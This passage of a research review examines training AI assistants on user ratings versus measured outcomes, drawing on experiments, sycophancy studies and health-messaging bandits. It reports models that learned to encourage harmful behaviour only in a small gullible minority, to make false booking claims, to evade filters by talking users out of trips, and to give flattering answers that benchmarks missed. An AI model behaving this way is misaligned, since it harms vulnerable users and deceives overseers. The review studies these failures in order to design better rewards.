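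The action-advice setting comes closest to a reward on life outcomes, because the rating depends on what the user does in the world and how it turns out. A typical user is unsure whether to try smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model earned higher ratings by getting more users to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic because harmful choices always turn out pleasantly. But an assistant rewarded whenever a user accepted a job would have the same incentive to get users to say yes.

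### Targeting a small minority

In these runs, a harmful answer could get better feedback from every simulated user. That is implausible for therapy, since many people would thank a therapist for an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with more varied users. A language model wrote their backgrounds, describing some as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Only the first group rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour.

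When 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to encourage harm among them and give everyone else sensible advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares. It also appeared when their backgrounds didn't describe these users as gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues. Gupta's threshold formula was meant to explain this result, but no threshold applied here because the model was targeting users.

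Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity would have missed most of this. Williams and colleagues ran them on the trained models and often found no change, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training. An average over many users can also hide harm to a few, even when it measures an objective outcome such as weight loss.

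The researchers also had one model write out its reasoning before each answer. The reasoning almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, sometimes by misreading her situation. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer. Still, a developer who checks a wellbeing assistant by reading its reasoning should expect it to mention wellbeing whether or not the advice is harmful.

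All the users in these experiments were language models, and a model told to play a gullible person may be more gullible than any real person. Williams and colleagues answer that the finding matters as long as a small share of real people give similar feedback. That is a fair defence of the claim that the incentive exists, but it is less informative about how often a commercial assistant would act on that incentive, since companies combine user feedback with many other training signals.

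### Safety training and filtering

As a first remedy, the researchers mixed examples from two public datasets of safe and unsafe answers into each round of training. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data, the model's behaviour in therapy talk improved only slightly. Its benchmark scores improved more, which made the model look safer than it was.

A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, also read each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction to spot harm, a written list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a low cut-off. In another version, the removed conversations went back into training as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting.

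The filter backfired in the booking setting. It caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, and the model stopped making them, but began talking users out of their trips instead. The filter usually let this through because a remark about the weather looks harmless. In therapy talk, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

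A judge of this kind is less easily swayed by flattery, but it reads the same conversation as the user and has no information about whether the ticket exists or whether the user started drinking again. A verified outcome would supply that information, but Williams and colleagues didn't test one. Carroll and colleagues had predicted that longer time spans would make slow influence on a user worthwhile. When Williams and colleagues extended the training to as many as ten steps, it became unstable and produced no marked increase in harm, so the prediction remains open.

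### Rating after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested their method of collecting ratings after a simulated outcome on three advice tasks, in which a chatbot helps someone choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Every case has three options, each with a price and eight features. The user has a requirement, such as a gluten-free menu, and has to ask the chatbot about the options because only the chatbot has the full list.

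Because the researchers knew every option's features, they could compute how good a decision was without asking anyone. Their measure, true utility, is 0 if the user picks nothing and −1 if she picks something that fails her requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest option that meets her requirement, divided by the price she paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $800 and she buys a suitable one for $1,000, the true utility is 0.8.

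Researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 simulated comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, when simulated users rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. By the end, the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. When the users found out whether the product met their requirement and then rated the chatbot, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

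Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the item.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the simulated outcome |
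|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned items | 64% | 23% |

Users rated the two chatbots almost identically straight after the chat. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, though one left its customers worse off than if they had stayed at home. These ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but they did correlate with it for the other.

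Some of the damage carried over to unrelated questions. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on a benchmark that includes tests for made-up facts, where higher is better. It scored 0.43 after shopping training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on delayed ratings. The drop is tiny, but the gain suggests that a model can learn some general truthfulness from a narrow task.

Shopping suits this method unusually well because the outcome is clear within a minute. Participants also chose goods they didn't want, to meet assigned requirements, and picked their questions from a short menu. Someone deciding whether to leave a marriage would get no such quick, clear outcome, and a simulated one would be only as good as the model's guess about her life.

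### What real users approve of

People like flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common such answers are. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where readers had voted that the poster was. On average, eleven widely used models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. On a separate set of statements describing harmful or deceptive acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

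Next, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version to affirm the user about as often as commercial models do, and another to be less affirming. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a companion experiment, 804 people read about invented conflicts and a single AI reply, and the effects were in the same direction but larger.

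The affirming chatbot's answers mentioned the other person less often and rarely considered that person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may explain the change. Answers can be one-sided in this way without stating anything false, so filtering out false statements would not make them balanced.

The researchers asked about willingness to make amends straight after the chat, and didn't follow up to see who apologised. Many people who feel they were in the right still get in touch a few days later. A follow-up could ask the other person in the dispute whether that happened.

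In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tension in everyday use. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The team used a language model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user will come away with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

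To see how users rated such conversations, the team examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with user ratings. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the harm involved false beliefs, value judgements or actions. The team then looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was far below average when they seemed to have acted on advice or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, and these conversations often contained expressions of regret. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages drafted by the assistant, and wrote that the messages hadn't sounded like them. So ratings can reflect a harm once the user has noticed it, but it is hard for users to notice that a belief they hold is false.

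This evidence is observational. Users choose whether to rate, and no one knows how they would have rated a different answer. Someone who wants to be told exactly what to text her ex-boyfriend may be pleased to get the text for reasons unrelated to being led astray. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it cannot be explained just by people rating personal conversations more kindly than technical ones.

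They also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, that had been trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For each of 360 invented prompts chosen to draw out disempowering replies, they generated up to 32 answers and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the replies neither much more nor much less disempowering. This result is milder than the thumbs data would suggest, and the test is probably closer to how companies train. It also means that the usual training gives little protection against disempowering replies.

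### Advice, mood and wellbeing weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute) examined whether a conversation with an assistant does people lasting good. This is different from whether they approve of it on the day. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, with the model given one of eight sets of instructions. A control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of all participants returned two to three weeks later.

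Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, which gives an idea of how readily people report following any chatbot suggestion. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the figure for those who discussed a problem from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

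Talking about a problem briefly lowered wellbeing compared with talking about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People whose chatbot had their personal details reported higher wellbeing than those whose chatbot didn't. The advice doesn't seem to have been dangerous. A separate model screened every reply, and Luettgau and colleagues later judged that 0.09% of the replies might have been harmful. One conversation may be too little to change a wellbeing score, or a pleasant chat about a hobby may help people as much as discussing a problem. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group that went without a conversation.

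The two findings together are awkward for a wellbeing reward of either kind. A reward on mood after the chat would again encourage an assistant to steer users off painful subjects. A reward on later behaviour would avoid this, but people say they act on the advice in large numbers after only 20 minutes. An assistant rewarded for what users do would therefore have considerable influence over its own reward. (The following is self-reported too. Nobody checked who had actually rung the doctor.)

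In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person used one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the relationship. The researchers set each version's friendliness by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers at different strengths, so users couldn't undo it by asking for a different tone.

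People felt better straight after talking to the friendly versions, by 2.5 percentage points more than with the cold ones, but that advantage shrank over the weeks. The friendly versions were also more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth session as users gradually tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the cold ones. At the end, questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing showed no benefit from friendliness. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of about 0.05 either way, so the trial would probably have detected even a small benefit.

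The friendly versions also made participants more attached, leaving them sadder when conversations ended and keener to have an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues included one test that didn't rely on self-reports. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier.

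The computer recorded every goodbye, so the count is accurate, but it is hard to interpret. People who said goodbye were on average much sadder to leave, which suggests attachment. But goodbyes were also common with the coldest version, and 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye only to be polite. A developer would have had trouble defending goodbyes as a sign that the assistant was either helping or harming people.

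In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had a summary of a personal questionnaire, and some had no information about the user. Personal information affected what people disclosed and how they responded to advice, but changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use, whichever chatbot people had. An assistant rewarded for improvement in such ratings since the user's first day would therefore get part of its reward just because time had passed. Comparing two groups of users over the same period avoids this problem.

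Apart from the goodbyes, nearly everything these trials measured was people's answers to questions, such as how right they felt, how lonely they were and whether they followed the advice. The trials are good evidence that a favourable opinion on the day is a poor guide to what people report later. None of them measured sleep or checked payroll records, so they don't show whether using those as rewards would have worked any better. They do support the modest change of asking users later, and asking about their lives instead of the chatbot.

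### Weight and blood sugar

In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025) used physical measurements to evaluate an AI programme. People with prediabetes have raised blood sugar that hasn't reached the level of diabetes, and they can lower their risk of diabetes by losing weight and exercising. HealthDay reports that the trial randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes to either an AI-led programme or remote human coaching. The AI programme consisted of a phone app and a digital scale that sent its readings to the app.

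Participants succeeded if they kept their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months, below the diabetes threshold throughout and also met a target such as losing 5% of their weight, or 4% with at least 150 minutes of activity a week. The success rate was 31.7% in the AI group and 31.9% in the human-led group (Gamble, 2025, *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention App Provides Similar Results to Human-Led Program*).

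The blood test is a verified outcome. The home scale is a weaker check, since it will weigh whoever stands on it.

The trial tested whether the AI programme was about as good as human coaching, and the results only roughly show that it was. With about 184 people in each group, the figures are compatible with a true difference of about nine percentage points in either direction. Every group had a programme, so the trial doesn't show how many of the 32% would have met the targets anyway. According to Medicine Matters (2025), a Johns Hopkins blog, the trial began in October 2021. That was over a year before ChatGPT was released, so the trial is weak evidence about assistants that hold open-ended conversations.

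The researchers judged the programme by weight and blood sugar, and the results don't show whether an assistant trained to improve these would pressure users. The trial's figures do show how the choice of whom to count can change a result. The AI programme matched the human coaches when everyone referred was counted. HealthDay reports that 93.4% of people referred to the AI programme started it, against 82.7% for the coaches. If nobody met the targets without starting, about 34% of those who started the AI programme met them, compared with 39% of those who started with a coach. An assistant rewarded only for results among people who start could raise its score by discouraging those least likely to lose weight from starting.

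## Working systems that learn from measured behaviour

Researchers used blood tests and home scales to judge the AI diabetes programme after people had taken part. Three other health programmes use a device's readings as the reward. In each, an algorithm chooses what to send a user, a device records what she does next, and the algorithm learns from that record without her having to rate anything. REINFORCE sends texts about diabetes pills, Oralytics prompts people to brush their teeth, and HeartSteps suggests short walks.

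All three systems use a form of contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, and none holds conversations. The algorithm picks from a short list of actions based on a person's situation, then updates its estimate of which action works best in which situation. A plain bandit optimizes only for the next reward, so it doesn't account for the chance that a message today will make someone less responsive next week.

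### Pill bottles

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes REINFORCE, a trial with 60 patients at a Massachusetts hospital. All had type 2 diabetes and an HbA1c of at least 7.5%, which is above the usual treatment target. Patients received an electronic bottle for each type of diabetes pill they took, and the cap recorded when they opened it. The researchers randomly assigned 29 patients to receive a daily text for six months and 31 to receive no such texts.

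The reward is the share of the day's doses that the caps record. If a patient takes K medicines,

r = (1/K) · Σ_k (doses recorded for medicine k / doses prescribed for medicine k).

Suppose a patient should take one pill once a day and another twice a day. If she opens the first bottle once and the second only in the morning, the reward is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

The algorithm received this number the next day and adjusted its choice of text. It chose whether to stress the benefits of taking the pills, stress the consequences of skipping them, or stay neutral. It also chose whether to report how many days the patient had taken her pills in the past week, whether to mention her loved ones, whether to give information or just a reminder, and whether to end with a question for reflection. The researchers had written 128 texts covering 47 combinations of these features, and the software picked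 at random among the texts that matched.

Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without them, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. After adjustment for differences between the groups at the start, such as education and number of medicines, the estimate rose to 13.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The trial was small, so the doubling of the estimate after adjustment is a reason for caution. Adherence also varied far more between patients than the researchers had expected when they chose the sample size. As they acknowledge, the comparison can't show whether the learning helped or whether a daily text chosen at random would have worked as well, because no group received unpersonalised reminders.

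The caps record when a bottle is opened, which doesn't always mean the patient took a pill. Lauffenburger and colleagues cite research showing that cap records correlate strongly with actual pill-taking, but a patient can open the bottle, get distracted and forget. A patient who takes out a week's pills at once will also appear to have missed doses, so the trial excluded people who wouldn't give up their pillboxes. Patients had little reason to cheat, because everyone received the same $50 gift card for taking part and the texts continued however many doses the caps recorded.

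The REINFORCE researchers measured other outcomes too, but their paper reports only adherence, so it doesn't show whether anyone's blood sugar fell. They cite an earlier trial of 27 people with diabetes, in which texts chosen by reinforcement learning led to more physical activity and lower HbA1c than standard weekly texts. In REINFORCE, the gain in adherence was concentrated among patients who started with an HbA1c below 9%, at 33.6 points according to the main text or 36.6 according to the abstract. Patients with higher blood sugar showed no significant gain. The paper suggests that they may have needed stronger treatment as well as better adherence. A reward based on pill-taking doesn't measure whether a prescription is strong enough.

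On the day of the text, adherence was 81.1% for negatively framed texts, 76.1% for positively framed ones and 90.7% for texts reporting the patient's own record. These figures don't show that the texts caused the differences, because the algorithm chose who received which text. Patients who rarely miss a dose may have received more reports of their good record, which would raise the average for those texts even if the texts changed nobody's behaviour.

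The algorithm favoured warnings in the first months and moved towards positive and neutral texts later. Its reward did not measure how warnings made patients feel, so if warnings had kept working, the reward would not have discouraged them, as in the earlier example of shaming people into losing weight. The algorithm also had data on each patient's age, sex, education and marital status, so it could in principle have learned to frighten only the patients who responded to fear. The main safeguard was that researchers had written every warning in advance.

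### Toothbrushes

The reward in Oralytics limits both how much behaviour counts and how often the system can interrupt people. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out the design before the trial. An electric toothbrush with sensors records B, the seconds of brushing, and P, the seconds during which the user presses too hard. Brushing quality is

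Q = min(B − P, 180).

The score is the number of seconds someone brushes without pressing too hard, capped at 180. Someone who brushes for 240 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 180 instead of 220. Someone who brushes for 100 seconds and presses too hard for 15 scores 85. Without the cap, the algorithm would be rewarded for getting people to brush for ten minutes, which is bad for their teeth and gums.

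The cap of 180 seconds is above the recommended two minutes, so the algorithm still gains when a person brushes for a third minute. The time spent pressing too hard is also subtracted before the cap is applied, which can cancel the penalty. A person who brushes for 300 seconds and presses too hard for 100 of them has 200 good seconds and still gets the full 180. If her brushing time were capped first, she would get 80.

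The researchers considered rewarding how evenly people brush the four quarters of the mouth. They left this out because the toothbrush could send the data only over Bluetooth when the user stood near its dock, and the data were available for about 82% of sessions in their pilot study. As a result, someone who spends two minutes on her front teeth scores 120. Without this measure, the reward is more reliable but captures less of what dentists care about.

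Twice a day, an hour before the user's usual brushing time, the algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. The researchers assumed that a prompt never makes the next brushing session worse. An algorithm rewarded only on Q would therefore have little reason to hold back, and users might start ignoring its messages. They subtracted a cost from the reward used in training:

R = Q − C.

C is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, C depends on the past week, with recent days counting more. The algorithm loses 100 points if the user has been brushing well, with an average quality above 111 seconds, and has received prompts on more than about half of the occasions. It also loses 100 points if she has received prompts on more than about 80% of occasions, however well she brushes. Both penalties can apply at once. After running simulations, the researchers planned to set each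 penalty at 100 points.

| Seconds brushed | Seconds pressing too hard | Prompt sent? | Past week: average quality, share of occasions with a prompt | Q | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 20 | No | Any | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 100 | 15 | No | Any | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| 130 | 10 | Yes | 120 seconds, 60% | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 15 | Yes | 60 seconds, 60% | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| 100 | 15 | Yes | 60 seconds, 85% | 85 | 100 | −15 |

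The algorithm gets only 20 points when a user brushes well for two minutes after a prompt, because she probably didn't need the prompt. It can prompt a poor brusher more often before the penalty applies.

The bandit ignores the later effects of its prompts, so the cost term lowers its immediate reward for annoyance that would appear later. Trella and colleagues kept Q as the measure of success and used R only for training. In their simulations, the algorithm trained without the cost term produced the lowest brushing quality in every setting. But they based the simulated users on data from 13 people who had never received a prompt, and programmed them to respond less after too many messages. The simulations therefore show that the cost term helps if people tire of prompts, but not whether people do.

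*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's run between September 2023 and July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each, and the algorithm made two decisions a day for each person, or 140 in total. Each Sunday it updated a single model using everyone's data. Because of software faults, the system saved seven participants' data incorrectly, which left 72 for analysis, and in two outages the phones of more than 20 people had to follow an old schedule of prompts.

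The researchers then tested whether the algorithm had learned anything in 16 situations, such as a morning when a poor brusher hadn't opened the app the day before. For each situation, they re-ran the trial 500 times with simulated participants on whom prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the algorithm's estimates in these simulations with its estimates in the real trial. The estimates differed in some situations. The algorithm had learned that prompts helped poor brushers in the evening if they had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app. It had also learned that morning prompts didn't help people who already brushed well, had received several prompts and were using the app.

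The estimated benefit of prompts rose during the trial for poor brushers in the morning who had received several prompts, but the re-runs produced a very similar rise by chance. A developer watching only the algorithm's estimates would have been misled into thinking it had learned that prompts worked, even though the toothbrush data were sound.

The 2024 paper leaves the main health analysis to a later publication, so it doesn't establish that the prompts improved people's brushing. A second phase, a randomised controlled trial, was due to start in spring 2025.

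### Steps

HeartSteps has changed its reward over several versions. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed the algorithm for the second version. Participants wear a Fitbit wristband, and five times a day the algorithm decides whether to suggest an activity that suits the moment. The immediate reward is the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes.

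The logarithm makes each extra step add less to the reward than the one before. Going from 100 steps to 200 adds about 0.69, the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000, while going from 3,000 to 4,000 adds only 0.29. The algorithm therefore gains more reward by getting an inactive person to walk than by getting an active person to add the same number of steps. This partly serves the same purpose as the cap in Oralytics, though the reward never stops rising.

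HeartSteps also accounts for the burden of messages. The algorithm keeps a running total, x, for each person. At each decision time it multiplies x by 0.95 and adds 1 if the person has received a suggestion since the last one:

x_new = 0.95 · x_old + (1 if a suggestion was sent, otherwise 0).

If someone receives suggestions at every opportunity, their total approaches 20. If the suggestions stop, it halves in under three days. The algorithm uses this total to estimate how much a new suggestion would reduce later activity, and the chance of sending one depends on how likely the immediate benefit is to exceed that loss. It sends nothing if the sensors indicate that the person may be driving.

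There was some evidence that suggestions were a burden. In the first version of HeartSteps, which tested suggestions at random on 37 healthy but inactive adults, the effect of a suggestion weakened the longer people had been in the study. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, explain that the second and third versions used the first version's data to estimate the future burden of a suggestion. Participants in the later versions had raised blood pressure, so the estimate came from a different population. The researchers accepted this because each participant produced too little data to estimate the burden reliably from their own data alone.

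The wristband counts some hand movements as steps, which becomes a bigger problem when people are paid for steps. The 30-minute window is a problem even when every step is real. If a user plans to walk to the shop at six o'clock and a suggestion at five gets her to go early, the algorithm receives a reward for the whole walk, although her total steps for the day don't change. A short window gives quick feedback, but it can't distinguish an extra walk from a rescheduled one.

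Results from the 2019 pilot are now mainly of historical interest. Liao and colleagues compared eight people's first week, when they wore the wristband but received no suggestions, with the weeks that followed. In the later weeks they took an average of 125 more steps in each 30-minute window, and seven of the eight increased their steps. The pilot had no comparison group, so the increase could have come from the suggestions, the rest of the app, the season or the novelty of taking part.

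The pilot was more informative about the algorithm's faults. One participant's estimated benefit from suggestions fell below zero, but the algorithm still sent them with a probability between 20% and 40%. Another, who had responded strongly, responded less and less from around 10 July, but the algorithm didn't noticeably cut back on suggestions until 16 July. The researchers were revising the algorithm to deal with both problems.

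The programme has since grown, with 59 people in its second version, 60 in its third and 79 in its fourth (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*). The fourth version ran in Southern California until October 2022 and followed each person for a year. Xu, Chang and colleagues use the data to build simulated users for testing new algorithms, while Gazi and colleagues use the programme to illustrate statistical methods. Neither group set out to test whether the later versions made people walk more, so the step gains in the pilot still need support from a controlled comparison.

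Xu and colleagues show how quickly a learned rule could go out of date. Participants in the second and third versions, in Seattle, walked most between noon and three. The later group, in Southern California, was most active in the early morning and late afternoon, possibly because of hybrid working after the pandemic. A rule learned in Seattle about when to interrupt people might work badly for the later group.

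According to Gazi and colleagues, the latest versions of HeartSteps have also changed the reward. An early diagram for the fifth version uses a person's "daily commitment to being active", and they mention feelings about physical activity as another possible reward. The change makes sense because HeartSteps aims to help people stay active, and steps in the next half hour are a poor guide to that. But a wristband can't record commitment, so the researchers would presumably have to ask users, which would reintroduce a subjective rating.

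### Fixed messages and open conversation

These programmes' rewards have gaps, but their algorithms can do little to exploit them. A doctor could read all 128 REINFORCE texts in an afternoon and remove any that seemed cruel. The Oralytics algorithm decides only whether to send a prompt, and the main HeartSteps algorithm only whether to send a suggestion. None of these algorithms can edit the cap records or the step count, talk a patient into an easier goal, or bring up an argument she had with her husband.

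The same limits make these systems less useful. If a REINFORCE patient skips her pills because they make her sick, the algorithm receives a lower reward and tries a different kind of reminder. A conversational assistant could ask why she stopped and suggest that she speak to her doctor. It could also invent arguments that no doctor had reviewed, such as that her children will grow up without her. Rewarding both systems on the same pill-bottle data would therefore create very different risks.

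Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, built a conversational coach that reads data people export from Apple's Health app, including their sleep and activity. Seven students used it on the web and rated 280 of its replies. Although the coach could see their health data, changes in their health were not part of its reward. The reward combined three things:

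R = α · (user's star rating) + β · (tool result) + γ · (engagement).

The tool result is +1 if a tool works, −1 if it fails and 0 if the coach doesn't use one. A web search succeeds if it gives at least one link and the evidence supports the claim. A program succeeds if it runs and produces a properly labelled chart, and an email or reminder succeeds if the system creates it. The engagement term is small and covers things like speed and clear structure. A developer can check the tool results, but they measure the assistant's work, so a properly labelled chart of a user's bad sleep earns +1 whether or not she sleeps better afterwards.

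This scoring also favours using tools. Searches in the pilot succeeded 81.6% of the time, so a search scored 0.816 − 0.184, or about +0.63, on average for its tool result, while answering directly scored zero. But users rated replies without tools higher, at 4.38 stars on average against 4.02. Ozolcer and Bae estimated from the logs that always using a tool would give the highest combined reward but make things worse for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The estimates for each group are very rough, because only seven users were divided into four groups, but they illustrate how a verified component of the reward can lead an assistant into a habit that some users dislike.

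Ozolcer and Bae propose keeping the language model fixed and using the reward only to choose which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. This gives the learning algorithm eight possible combinations, a short list like those in the three health programmes. The model could still say something harmful, but the reward couldn't train it to do so more often.

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google Research, come closer to using a health outcome to steer a conversational coach. They combine resting heart rate, daily steps, hours of sleep and minutes of vigorous activity into a "health age", based on published links between these measures and diseases such as diabetes and heart failure. A second model, trained on wearable data from about 97,000 people, predicts how a user's readings would change over 12 weeks if she walked, slept or exercised differently.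 The system ranks possible changes by how much they would lower her health age, with a penalty for effort and within safety limits. A language model then turns the best options into a coaching plan.

The effort penalty is similar to the message cost in Oralytics, but it counts the work the plan requires of the user instead of the number of interruptions. One weakness of the target is that three of the four main ingredients of health age are behaviours a plan can prescribe. If a plan prescribes more walking, the simulated user walks more and her projected health age falls, even if her resting heart rate stays the same. The predictions also come from data on how people chose to live, so people who exercised more may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

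Lee and colleagues asked lifestyle coaches to compare these plans with plans based only on the user's past data, without telling them which was which. The coaches preferred the new plans 71.4% of the time and expected people to stick to them better. Clinicians rated the exercise limits safe 99.2% of the time for the new plans and 97.6% of the time for the others. No user followed either kind of plan during the study, so the evidence is expert opinion about a prediction.

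A developer could go further and train the coach on later changes in users' real readings. The effort penalty would then be too narrow, because a coach that can write anything can burden people with its tone as well as the amount of exercise it asks for.

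## Statistics: delay, noise and attributing an outcome to an assistant

An electric toothbrush shows within minutes whether someone brushed after a prompt. Getting a job takes much longer and may have little to do with the assistant. A user might ask for help with her CV in March and start work in June. In between, she might have forty other conversations with the assistant, hear about a vacancy from her cousin, and see a warehouse open nearby. The payroll record would accurately show that she was hired, but not what the March conversation contributed.

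### Credit for a distant outcome

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions produced a later result. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. *MICA* (2026), a training method for emotional-support chatbots, starts from this sum:

R_t = Σ_i≥t γ^(i−t) · r_i

Here r_i is the reward at turn i, and γ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Liao, Klasnja and Murphy (2019) point out in *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* that even with γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for only 0.37 of its value, and one 200 steps later for 0.13. HeartSteps makes five decisions a day, and at that rate a job found after three months would count for about 0.01 of its value. Liao and colleagues weight all rewards equally, because people get used to messages or tire of them only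 gradually.

Equal weighting gives every conversation since March the same credit for the job, including one in April where the assistant gave bad advice about salary. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, describes the reverse case, in which dozens of correct steps get the same penalty as one wrong step early in the task. Anderson and colleagues add that as feedback becomes sparse and noisy, training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. A developer who combines a rare employment reward with constant thumbs-up ratings may end up training mostly on the ratings.

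### How many people a comparison needs

Nobody can see what would have happened to the same woman without the March conversation, but developers can compare groups. For a yes-or-no outcome, a standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of users who have the outcome at the start, and d is the difference to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. If 60% of users are employed at the start, p(1 − p) is 0.24 and the numerator is 3.84.

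| Difference in employment | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,536 |
| 1 percentage point | 38,400 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 3,840,000 |

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a Californian job programme for people on welfare. In Riverside, the county best known for its results, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. It would be surprising if one conversation about a CV achieved a fiftieth as much as that entire programme, so single conversations belong near the bottom row.

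The reward for one conversation is almost pure noise. The user's score is 1 if she has a job and 0 if she doesn't, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. If the conversation raised her chance of work by 0.1 percentage points, that is nearly 500 times the effect.

Training can average over many noisy scores, and large companies have plenty of users. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. But an assistant has to learn what to do in thousands of different situations. Suppose a developer wants to know whether to encourage or challenge each of 20 kinds of job-seeker, and the choice makes a 1-point difference. Answering this one question about tone would take about 1.5 million people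 and months of waiting.

Sleep gives a stronger signal because the wristband records an amount every night. For averages, the rule becomes n = 16σ²/d², where σ is the standard deviation between people and d is the difference to detect. If σ is 60 minutes, detecting a 5-minute difference takes 2,304 people per group. If people's earlier readings explain three quarters of the variation, adjusting for them cuts the number to 576.

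### Measuring sooner

The simplest way to deal with delay is to measure the outcome over a short window, like the 30 minutes in HeartSteps. This has some support from Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, where most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects are rarely in opposite directions, and that the short-term effect on the outcome of interest is often hard to improve on as a forecast of the long-term effect.

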